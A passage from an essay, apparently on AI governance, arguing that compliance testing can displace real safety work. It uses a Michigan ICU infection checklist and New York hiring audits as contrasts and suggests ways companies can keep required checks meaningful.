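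Someone also needs the power to act on a bad result. The Incidental Economist describes a programme in 108 intensive care units in Michigan that used a checklist to prevent infections from catheters. Except in emergencies, staff stopped colleagues who weren't following the correct steps. The programme also supplied carts with the right equipment and regularly gave teams their infection figures. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. New York's hiring auditors, by contrast, can only report a ratio, and the law doesn't require the employer to act on it.

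A company can look for displacement by asking what it would do differently if a required test went badly. If it would delay the release, the test deserves an expert's time. If it would do nothing, it should change the test or, where the law requires that test, meet the requirement with as little work as it honestly can. Compliance staff can take over much of the copying and formatting, so researchers spend their time on evidence only they can produce. The company could also give each new internal check an expiry date, so someone has to argue for keeping it.

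The risk that compliance work will displace safety work is greatest at frontier developers, where the same few people may have to study new hazards and document known ones. The payroll company has no safety researchers whose time compliance could take. The compliance officer's questions to the supplier and the programmers' 60 test tasks may be the only safety work anyone there does on the agent.
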